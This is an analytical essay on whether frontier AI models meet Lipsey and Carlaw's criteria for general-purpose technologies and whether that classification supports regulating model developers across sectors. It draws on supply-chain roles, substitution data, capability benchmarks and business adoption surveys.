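# Lipsey and Carlaw's criteria for general-purpose technologies and the case for regulating frontier AI models across sectors

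## What are the criteria, and what would horizontal regulation mean?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that makes many further inventions possible. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists coined the term in the 1990s to help explain long-run growth. Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, writing with Clifford Bekar, later drew up a widely used set of criteria for deciding which technologies qualify.

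Economists now routinely call AI a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026), for instance, places it alongside the steam engine and the Internet. Legislators must decide whether to regulate the few companies that train the most capable models or the hospitals, banks and employers that use them. A tempting argument for the first option is that AI is like electricity, which changed every industry, so the law should deal with AI at its source rather than one industry at a time.

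Whether that argument works affects who has to comply and what the rules cover. A rule on the models binds a handful of companies and reaches every later use, including the harmless ones. Regulating uses instead means binding thousands of organisations, and it can miss a fault that all their products share.

### From growth theory to four criteria

*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a 2018 review of the field by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, describes two literatures that long developed in parallel. Historians wrote about particular technologies, such as the heavy plough and the printing press, while growth theorists mostly reduced technology to a single number. In the textbook model, output is Y = A·f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. Economists usually estimated A's contribution as the growth left over after accounting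 for capital and labour. In such a model, a steam engine and a better broom differ only in how much they raise A.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg broke with this in "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?", a 1992 working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. According to Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, the pair picked out technologies with two features. These were generality of purpose and "innovation complementarity", meaning that the technology opens opportunities for other inventors rather than arriving as a finished solution. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also thought that such technologies often supply one generic function, such as rotary motion for the steam engine. Historians objected that early steam engines moved back and forth. Lipsey's group later left the generic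 function out of its tests, partly to avoid such arguments.

Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw published their own account in 1998. It had four characteristics, which they called necessary and sufficient:

- scope for improvement
- a wide variety of uses
- strong complementarities with existing or potential technologies
- complementarity with firms' other inputs, so that workers and machines become more productive around the new technology

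In *Engines of Power*, a study of electricity and military strength, Ding and Dafoe (2021) take a distinction from the 1998 text. "Variety of uses" means the number of different things a technology does, and "range of uses" means the number of industries and people that use it. A computer has both, while a screw has enormous range but almost no variety, since every industry uses screws but only to fasten things together.

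The 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*, runs to almost 600 pages. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, reviewing it for EH.Net, found at least two books inside it, one on general-purpose technologies and one on why the West grew rich first (Mokyr (2006) saw little connection between them). Rogers and Luccioni's *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, restates the book's test for readers in AI. To qualify, a technology must meet four criteria:

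1. It is a single, recognisable generic technology.
2. It has much scope for improvement at first and comes into wide use across the economy.
3. It has many different uses.
4. It creates many spillovers.

In *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory*, a keynote address that summarises the book, Lipsey (2007) uses "spillover" for the whole chain of new products, processes and ways of organising work that a technology makes possible. Lipsey says this is broader than "externality", which economists use for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. For example, a factory owner who buys electricity and then rearranges the plant around small motors has produced a spillover in this sense, even if nobody outside the transaction has gained or lost.

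By these criteria the authors counted 24 technologies in roughly ten thousand years. They include materials (bronze), power sources (the steam engine), information technologies (the computer), means of transport (the railway) and forms of organisation (the factory system). Bronze illustrates the scale of change Lipsey has in mind. Bronze shields and spears let a large Mesopotamian force surround a small one and destroy it with few losses. Within a couple of centuries, on Lipsey's account, multi-city empires had formed and kings had replaced priests as rulers.

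The list's boundaries are unclear. Lipsey's 2007 version has 25 entries. One is the heavy plough, which Lipsey admits lacks multiple uses but which transformed farming when farming was perhaps 95% of the economy. Another is nanotechnology, which had not yet had much effect but which Lipsey included for its potential. Mokyr asked why ships and printing presses belong on the list when each has only one kind of output, and why the wheel counts but the pulley and the ball-bearing do not.

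Writers on AI tend to use a shorter list of criteria. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early estimate of how many jobs language models might affect, cites the 2005 book for three traits: pervasiveness, improvement over time, and spillovers with their accompanying inventions. *AI and the Economy* also lists three conditions and finds that AI meets them all. Both lists omit the first criterion, that the technology be a single recognisable one, which Rogers and Luccioni thought language models failed outright.

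### The 2018 revision

In their 2018 review, Bekar and colleagues replaced the earlier lists with six characteristics. The first three concern technological complementarity, meaning that one party's technology raises the value of other parties' technologies or makes new inventions possible for them. A general-purpose technology complements the technologies that support it, as when engineers use computers to design chips for better computers. It also complements the technologies it enables. Electricity made the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the Internet possible. Some of the technologies that follow change society and politics, as social media have.

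The fourth characteristic is that the technology has no close substitutes, and the fifth is that it has a wide array of applications. The sixth is that it starts crude and grows more complex, so nobody can say exactly when it qualifies. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but whether it qualified in the years between is open to argument.

The economic historian Alexander Field had pointed out that a felt-tipped pen is general-purpose too, if generality is all that counts. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen lacks the characteristic "no close substitutes", because it has many. Cave and colleagues reject this characteristic because almost every technology on anyone's list has some substitute. In the 1930s, for example, the gas and electricity industries competed hard for the household market. Their objection is fair for stoves, which can run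 on either, but not for computers or electron microscopes, which only electricity can run. The characteristic therefore seems to hold for some uses of a technology and fail for others.

The review also offers two definitions. The narrow one requires a single technology, or a closely related group of technologies, with many uses across most of the economy. The broad one requires only wide use across most of the economy, even if the use is always the same. Both also require that the technology keep evolving in efficiency and range, and that it set off a cascade of inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity meets the narrow definition. The three-masted sailing ship, the railway and the printing press each have one generic use, so they meet only the broad definition, which the review favours. The phrase "or closely related group" makes the first criterion considerably looser in the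 2018 wording than in the 2005 wording, so it is easier to classify AI as a general-purpose technology under the later version.

Neither definition includes growth, productivity or any other effect on the economy as a whole. Other economists had included such effects. In 2005, for example, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau reserved the term for methods "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact." Bekar and colleagues object that such a definition settles in advance whether general-purpose technologies always have large effects, which research should determine. Their example is the laser. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many later developments would have been impossible without them. Yet lasers caused no upheaval, because they fitted into existing factories, firms and institutions. A technology can therefore meet every criterion and disrupt very little, so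 a regulator cannot infer from the classification alone how much disruption to expect.

Lipsey and Carlaw direct their analysis at growth theory and defend the category as useful for modelling growth. They prefer the broad definition for the same reason, since a narrow one would leave at most one general-purpose technology in each era and they want to study how several interact. They also say that each level of abstraction suits its own class of questions. Where to place a legal duty is a fine-grained question, and they say that the more abstract theories do not help with those.

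The policy discussion in Lipsey's 2007 address was about using patents and support for research to get more new technology and spread it faster. It did not cover the safety of the technology. Even on these subjects, Lipsey concluded that advice has to be specific to its context, with few rules that hold everywhere.

Lawyers can still borrow the concept of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues compare it to monopoly, which also divides a continuum for convenience and has been useful in competition law. But economists also explained to lawyers why monopoly is harmful, which is that a firm without rivals can raise prices and restrict output. The four criteria for general-purpose technologies include no comparable explanation of harm.

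### From developer to user

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. The developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several other organisations usually stand between the developer and the people the model affects.

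*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the case of a healthcare app. One organisation trains a large language model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller body of specialised material. By the time the app exists, at least four participants have contributed to it, and others may have supplied computing power or data. The app's maker is a downstream developer, a hospital that adopts the app is a deployer, and the doctor who types in a question is a user. If the first organisation releases a faulty update, the fault can spread to every product built on the model.

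Sources define "downstream developer" and "deployer" differently. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that "downstream developer" has no generally accepted definition and applies it to anyone who modifies another company's foundation model. Other sources also include companies that build a product on the model without altering it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the organisation that adapts the model the deployer and treats a bank as a professional user, whereas the EU's AI Act treats the bank as the deployer.

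Making a model and making a product from it are not sharply separate. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that use their own legal data and expertise to fine-tune OpenAI's models, then sell the results to end users. OpenAI supplies the base models and, for a fee, the computers on which the fine-tuning runs. A company can also hold several roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a supplier of models to others and the deployer of its own chatbot. Since one company may owe several sets of duties, a law has to assign them by role.

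Knowledge is also spread along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that users know best what they will do with a system, and therefore what happens if it fails, but may not know about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Developers tend to know more about those weaknesses and less about how the system will be used. Every proposal about where to place the rules has to account for the fact that no one has all the relevant information.

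### Three kinds of rule

An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, distinguishes horizontal from vertical regulation. A horizontal approach covers the many effects of AI with one comprehensive law. A vertical approach writes separate rules for different applications or types of AI. The analysis finds neither approach in pure form. The draft Act leaned toward the horizontal approach but left the exact requirements to standards bodies and courts. China wrote one regulation for recommendation algorithms and another for synthetic media, but both rely on a common registry in which companies must file their algorithms.

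For the question of where duties should fall, a division into two is too coarse. Three kinds of rule need separate names.

A **model-layer rule** gives a model's developer a duty that applies however anyone later uses the model. The AI Act has some of these rules. For example, it requires developers of general-purpose models, with certain exemptions, to keep technical documentation on them.

A **cross-sector use rule** covers a kind of use in every industry. The draft Act treated AI for hiring as high-risk and set requirements for it before and after it reached the market. The requirements were the same for a bank as for a brewery, and they applied to simple scoring programs as well as frontier models.

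A **sectoral rule** comes from the regulator of one field. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviews diagnostic software as a medical device, it applies medical law, which does not cover banking.

"Horizontal" covers both the model-layer rule and the cross-sector use rule, because both apply across industries. An argument for one can therefore easily be presented as an argument for the other. The Carnegie paper lists real advantages of horizontal regulation. It gives businesses predictable requirements, lets governments concentrate on problems that recur everywhere, such as transparency, and fills gaps where overstretched sectoral regulators cannot keep up. A good law on hiring, lending and policing tools could deliver much of that without placing any duty on the developers of frontier models.

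A writer on Lawfare rightly argues that a proposed digital agency should regulate AI as it appears in the industries under its jurisdiction, but should have no authority over AI "as such" or over the providers of general-purpose systems. Someone could accept the whole Carnegie case for horizontal rules and still agree that this agency should not have that authority.

A government can use all three kinds of rule together. The dispute is over whether meeting Lipsey and Carlaw's criteria is a reason to adopt model-layer rules.

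### The argument and its missing premise

Written out in full, the case from classification to regulation has three steps:

1. Frontier models meet the four criteria for a general-purpose technology.
2. A technology that meets the four criteria should be regulated at the level of the technology itself.
3. Therefore frontier models need model-layer rules.

The second step is the linking premise, which people rely on but seldom state when they move from "AI is the new electricity" to "AI needs its own comprehensive law." Economists and historians can settle most of the first step with evidence. The linking premise is a claim about what the law ought to do, so evidence about adoption or productivity cannot establish it.

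Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion needs some further support. Bekar and colleagues strictly define a technology as knowledge of how to make and use something, and no single artefact can represent all of that knowledge. A frontier model is an artefact owned by one company. Regulating the technology could just as well mean regulating chips, training methods or published research.

Cave and colleagues come close to the linking premise when they say that the label may help to identify technologies that need special intervention, "including regulation". But the policies they list for such technologies also include research funding, technical standards, government purchasing and regulatory forbearance, which means deliberately regulating less. Classifying a technology as general-purpose does not determine which of these policies to choose.

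Several participants in the debate start from the same classification but reach the opposite conclusion. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment Regarding AI Accountability Policy* argues that a general-purpose technology has both promising and harmful applications, so any new rules should narrowly target specific harms rather than the technology itself. Nicole Foster, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, argued that AI's "incredible breadth of sectoral applications" would make a horizontal law "a bit of a fool's errand" (openparliament.ca). Foster said that managing harm depends on the particular data, the population and the people who interact with the system, which sectoral regulators know best, but expected some kind of backstop to be necessary. The think tank CEPA says that regulators dealt with steam one problem at a time, such as rail safety.

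These arguments have the same gap. Breadth of use makes a single rulebook hard to write, as Foster says, but it also means that one defective model can cause trouble in many places at once, which is a reason to examine the model itself. Anyone who wants the criteria to settle the case for or against horizontal regulation has to show that something in them (the improvement, the many uses or the spillovers) creates a problem that one party in the supply chain is better placed to fix than the others.

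If nobody can show that, model-layer rules may still be justified on other grounds. For example, if only the developer could test a model for a dangerous ability before anyone gets access to it, that would be a reason to put a duty on the developer. The reason would apply equally to a model that failed all four criteria.

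## Are frontier models a single generic technology?

Frontier models may have the most trouble meeting the first of Lipsey and Carlaw's four criteria, that of being a single technology. Korzinov and Savin (2016), in *Pervasive Enough?*, quote the full 2005 wording, which also requires the technology to be "recognizable as such over its whole lifetime". An engineer from 1800, for example, would have recognised a steam engine built in 1900, though it was far more powerful.

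Rogers and Luccioni's *Position* says in a single sentence that large language models do not meet the first criterion, and refers back to its earlier discussion of the term "large language model". Researchers, journalists and US senators all use the term, but nobody has settled how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) make a model large, whether it must have a particular design, or whether a model that also handles images counts.

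The pair then propose their own definition, under which a large language model can generate text, has learned from at least a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and can apply what it learned to other tasks. They admit that the billion-token threshold is arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT models fit this definition, and so does BERT, a much smaller Google model from 2018. Even n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, can fit. A category that includes both n-gram models and GPT-4 does not look much like a single technology.

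Still, the argument mainly shows that the term has unclear borderline cases, and such a term can have clear central ones. Rogers and Luccioni note that most of the models that currently fit their definition are text generators with the same underlying design, the transformer. The lack of an agreed definition leaves the first criterion unsettled, which is a weaker conclusion than their flat denial that it is met.

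### Electricity was never just the dynamo

Bekar and colleagues had already answered a similar objection about electricity. Alexander Field complained that economists had identified electric power with the dynamo. He wrote that inventors had been working on dynamos for decades and that the steam turbine made commercial power possible. Bekar and colleagues concede that the 2005 book seemed to put too much weight on the dynamo and the year 1867. But they say the general-purpose technology was the knowledge of how to generate and distribute electricity. The dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter, the transformer and the transmission lines each embodied part of that knowledge, and none was the critical invention.

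Bekar and colleagues treat biotechnology the same way. Other researchers had named one technique, recombinant DNA, as the general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues reply that singling out one element leads to unproductive arguments about which element really counts, and hides that the knowledge keeps growing.

On this view, the variety among language models does little to weaken the claim that they are one technology. BERT and the latest frontier model can be early and late products of the same growing body of knowledge, as the computers of 1945 and 1960 were.

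The same reply applies to much of a second objection. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is a system whose algorithms, computing power and data have to advance together, whereas a general-purpose technology stands alone. A self-driving car, for example, needs more accurate algorithms as well as faster chips that drain the battery less. AI's components do have to advance together, but so did electricity's generators, lines and appliances, and Bekar and colleagues list such mutual support among their six characteristics.

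However, if a technology is a body of knowledge that includes related knowledge, almost anything could count as a "single" technology. The reply therefore needs some limit on how broad the category can be.

### Four candidates

Bekar and colleagues limit the category by distinguishing general-purpose technologies from general-purpose principles. People use a principle to develop a range of technologies, while a technology is the knowledge behind a particular activity that creates value. Mechanical advantage is a principle, and knowing how to make a lever is a technology. Understanding the genetic code was likewise a principle, which became biotechnology once scientists could cut DNA at a chosen point, sort the fragments and join them.

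**Machine learning**, the set of methods by which computers extract patterns from data, looks more like a principle than a technology. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that one type of algorithm can work across many tasks even though each system trained with it does only one. Machine learning could still count as a technology because training a model is itself an activity that creates value, but that technology would include everything from spam filters to protein models. The wider field of AI is even less clearly defined, and *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes it as a composition of technological fields "without precise boundaries".

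**The transformer** is a design for neural networks that engineers can build from directly, so it is a technology. But like the dynamo, it is one part of a larger body of knowledge. If every developer switched to a better design, customers would still buy much the same service, and nobody would conclude that a new general-purpose technology had replaced the old one.

**Foundation models** are the best candidate. Training and adapting them is a definite and fairly new activity. As recently as 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote that neural networks were, with rare exceptions, tied to the task they performed. The category includes language, image and protein models, but these plausibly form the kind of closely related group that the 2018 wording allows.

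"Frontier model" is a less stable category, because a foundation model belongs to it only until better ones overtake it. Rogers and Luccioni also quote a definition that adds "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", a phrase its authors admit is vague. People could recognise the foundation model, rather than the frontier model, as the same technology over its whole lifetime.

**One trained model** has much clearer boundaries. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, define a "model version" as a specific set of trained weights that a developer releases on a specific date and sells under a specific name and price. A version's capability does not change after release, although people may find better ways to use it. Because a general-purpose technology has to keep improving, a version is better classed as an artefact, comparable to one make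 of dynamo.

The most plausible candidate for a general-purpose technology is therefore a body of knowledge that nobody owns, since the candidate with an obvious owner does not qualify.

### Two meanings of "AI"

Economists who call AI a general-purpose technology do not all mean the same thing by "AI". *AI and the Economy* considers AI as a whole and counts the inventions it makes possible in medicine, finance and transport. The OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* considers only systems that generate content, and finds "considerable potential" for them to qualify. *GPTs are GPTs* considers language models. None of these works tests whether its subject is a single technology, so none had to justify its choice of subject. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) had already noted that the literature specifies the concept of AI in several ways.

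AI's usefulness in every industry does not show that frontier models are the technology every industry uses, or that the law should regulate them. The mistake is easy to miss because frontier models are AI, but the AI that is useful across industries includes far more than frontier models.

Robotaxis and specialised weather models, which learn from past records of the atmosphere, both count as uses of AI. Vannuccini and Prytkova list autonomous vehicles among the new products that AI made possible. But a company can build either without a frontier language model, in which case a law that makes OpenAI test its GPT models has no effect on the car or the forecast.

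Bender argues that systems for predicting protein shapes, playing Go and transcribing speech are separate and purpose-built, and that giving them all one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. This is right about AI as a whole but does not fit frontier models, since Zhang and colleagues track the same models across twelve uses, from programming to translation and trivia. The case that frontier models meet Lipsey and Carlaw's criteria should rest only on the range of uses of those models, excluding other AI systems such as robotaxis.

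Sceptics can make the same mistake. When Rogers and Luccioni say that language models are not widely used, they cite studies from 2018 to 2021, which came out before ChatGPT and mostly concern AI more broadly.

The two meanings may come to overlap more. If carmakers build their driving systems on frontier models, a fault in one of those models could affect how cars drive. Regulators would have to examine how each product is built to find out whether it depends on a frontier model, because they cannot infer this from the statement that AI is a general-purpose technology.

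### Could people do without it?

AI in general and one company's model also differ on the 2018 characteristic "no close substitutes". Bekar and colleagues break it into two conditions: no other combination of technologies can produce the application, and the application does not work without the technology. They test electricity by imagining that everyone loses it and turns to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the Internet. The number of technologies that would disappear is a rough measure of how general-purpose electricity has become.

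In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova concluded that AI lacked the characteristic. They argued that firms could analyse their business data in other ways, and that the older methods were often more reliable. They also wrote that the industries that relied on AI would not collapse if everyone stopped using it.

AI has improved a great deal since then, but the result also depends on how one describes the application. A human driver is an excellent substitute for AI if a robotaxi's application is a ride across town, but there is no substitute if the application is a car with nobody at the wheel. The thought experiment does not determine which description to use. AI in general probably passes the test with products that could not exist without it, such as chatbots that can discuss anything, and fails it with much office work that people did before and could do again.

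An individual company's model more clearly fails to qualify as a single generic technology. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app makers buy access to models from almost every major developer and can switch between them by changing one string of text. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it kept about 4%. Newer versions from rival companies took four fifths of the lost share.

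These figures come from the buyers who can switch most easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to switch more slowly. The pattern also varies by use. A frontier version's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, while its share of translation did not decline.

Other studies of OpenRouter found more loyalty. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet model fell, but use of rivals' models did not obviously change. *State of AI* (2026) found that demand responded little to price and concluded that language models are "not yet a commodity".

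Loyalty to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, may be weakening. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% of the traffic. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of models, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

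A preference for one model does not show that it lacks close substitutes. A customer may pay extra for Claude and still be able to build the same product on Gemini. Fradkin also found that all four popular apps in the study used a mix of models, so they could probably have kept running without any one of them.

Because customers can switch easily between models, a rule has to cover every model of the same kind. If it bound only one company's model, many customers could move to a rival the same day. But this follows from competition among sellers, and it applies equally to products such as car tyres.

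### A matter of degree

Field also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify treating general-purpose technologies as a coherent class. Bekar and colleagues answer that all three have the six characteristics, and that a theory is supposed to leave some differences out. Quoting their 2005 book, they add that the difference between these technologies and others is "a matter of degree", so some other technologies will always almost qualify.

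This is a good defence of the category for modelling growth, though even economists sometimes need to distinguish between the technologies in it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, compare the Internet with AI and argue that adoption depends on each technology's distinct benefits and on the cost of the further inventions that users need in order to benefit from it.

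When a law depends on a matter of degree, it needs a cut-off, and legislators often choose a number, as they do with speed limits. Some AI laws use the amount of computing that went into training a model. But there is no agreed measure of how general-purpose a technology is. Bekar and colleagues knew of no quantitative data on their six characteristics and relied on historical research instead.

They also hold that researchers can prove that a technology is general-purpose but usually cannot prove that it is not, because later work may find characteristics that earlier work missed. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which finding an angel would prove that angels exist but failing to find one would not prove that none do. Researchers can rule a technology out only if they can list all its uses, as they can for the screw. Historians can accept this uncertainty, but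 a company that wanted to show that its model fell outside the law would have almost no way to do so.

A law also needs someone to carry out the duty, and the general knowledge of how to build foundation models is not a person or company that can do so. A regulator can require the company that releases a particular version of a model to keep records, and the version's name and release date make clear what the requirement covers. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it, so the law still has to say which of them is responsible.

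Versions also do not last long. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months and stop offering it after sixteen. A regulator that spent a year assessing a version would often finish as the developer was withdrawing it. The capability that a developer carries into its next versions lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it loses roughly 40 to 50% of its value in a year, while a frontier version loses 96%.

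Regular updates to frontier models favour a continuing duty on the developer, such as testing each version before release, over a one-off judgement about a single model. The same reasoning applies to flu vaccines, which manufacturers also update regularly, even though they have only one use.

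## Do frontier models keep improving and have many uses across the economy?

Lipsey and Carlaw's second criterion is that a technology starts with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used across the economy. Their third is that it has many different uses. Ding and Dafoe distinguish two kinds of breadth, range and variety. Surveys of which industries use AI measure its range, while records of what people ask chatbots to do measure its variety.

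### Improvement on the same work

OpenAI's researchers hand many of their tasks to coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming jobs on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often those agents finished without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

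However, the researchers did not delegate identical tasks in both months. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that they may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which jobs agents handle well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they instead began delegating harder jobs, the figures would understate the improvement.

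METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, so the exact figure may not hold for other work.

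Results can also improve because people spend more on AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) that labour productivity rises only when people accomplish more without higher input costs. By that standard, OpenAI's figures are ambiguous. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, so extra spending may account for some of the higher success rate.

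Baily and colleagues find that the technology has become cheaper to build and run. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chip design, released that year, let language models produce text about four times as fast for a similar amount of power.

### Fast progress on checkable tasks, slower progress on judgement

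METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks and then has models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of frontier models had been doubling every four months, a pace that would increase it eightfold in a year.

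The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at ten hours might really be about four hours or 23 hours.

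The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. A model can therefore go from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks with little real improvement, but going from thirty minutes to five hours takes much more.

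The commentator Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason to distrust forecasts that extend the benchmark trend. It casts little doubt on whether frontier models meet the criterion, because the criterion requires scope for improvement without setting a speed, and OpenAI's internal figures are rising too.

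Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni noted that the latest language models at the time still made mistakes when adding numbers. OpenAI has since made progress on questions that had defeated mathematicians and computer scientists for years, in fields that range from geometry to cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve).

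Models do worse at tasks that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks added for METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Performance also varies within OpenAI's research, where agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

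The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

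These shortcomings are compatible with the second criterion, because a general-purpose technology usually starts crude. They also help explain why many firms that use AI do not yet use it much.

### How many firms use it, and how much

The best official evidence on AI's range of uses comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026, *AI and Employment*) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025.

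The Bureau then changed the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to draft emails could now answer yes. A chart that joins the old and new figures into one line will therefore show a surge in adoption that mostly reflects the new wording.

Under the new wording, use has grown steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, shows that the share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. Later figures may not be comparable, because on 19 October an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence".

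AI use varies widely between sectors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates of 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally. Agriculture, transport and construction also lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which ranks sectors nationally. Some lagging sectors may be catching up. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) tracks five large sectors and finds that workers' use of generative AI has grown fastest in manufacturing.

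Other sources give very different totals because they cover different firms or define AI use differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reweights the Census answers by employment, so large firms count more. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives in four countries. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, and Baily and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

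| Source | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data in Kent Applied, October 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, November 2025 to January 2026 | US businesses, weighted by employment | Any business function, last two weeks | 32% |
| FRED Blog, September 2026 | Businesses | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
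| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Firms of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, cited by Baily and colleagues, November 2025 | Mainly large corporations | Firm uses AI | 88% |

Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the Census and McKinsey figures to firm size. McKinsey surveyed firms it could easily reach, many of them large corporations, while the Census sample is representative and includes only a few large corporations. Size may not explain the whole gap, since Willison's chart shows only 40.7% even for businesses with 250 or more employees. The Census figure is the best one for a claim about the whole economy.

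All these figures count any use at all. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletter counts the same as one that uses it to help diagnose patients. AI use looks far lower in surveys that measure how much people use it. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily.

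The effects so far are correspondingly small. Nine in ten of the executives reported no impact on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. When the Census Bureau asked businesses whether AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months, 95.7% said no, according to Tabarrok. These small effects do not count against the criterion, because Lipsey and Carlaw do not include economic effects in their definition. But managers use AI for only ninety minutes a week, so it is still far less central to their work than electricity is to a factory.

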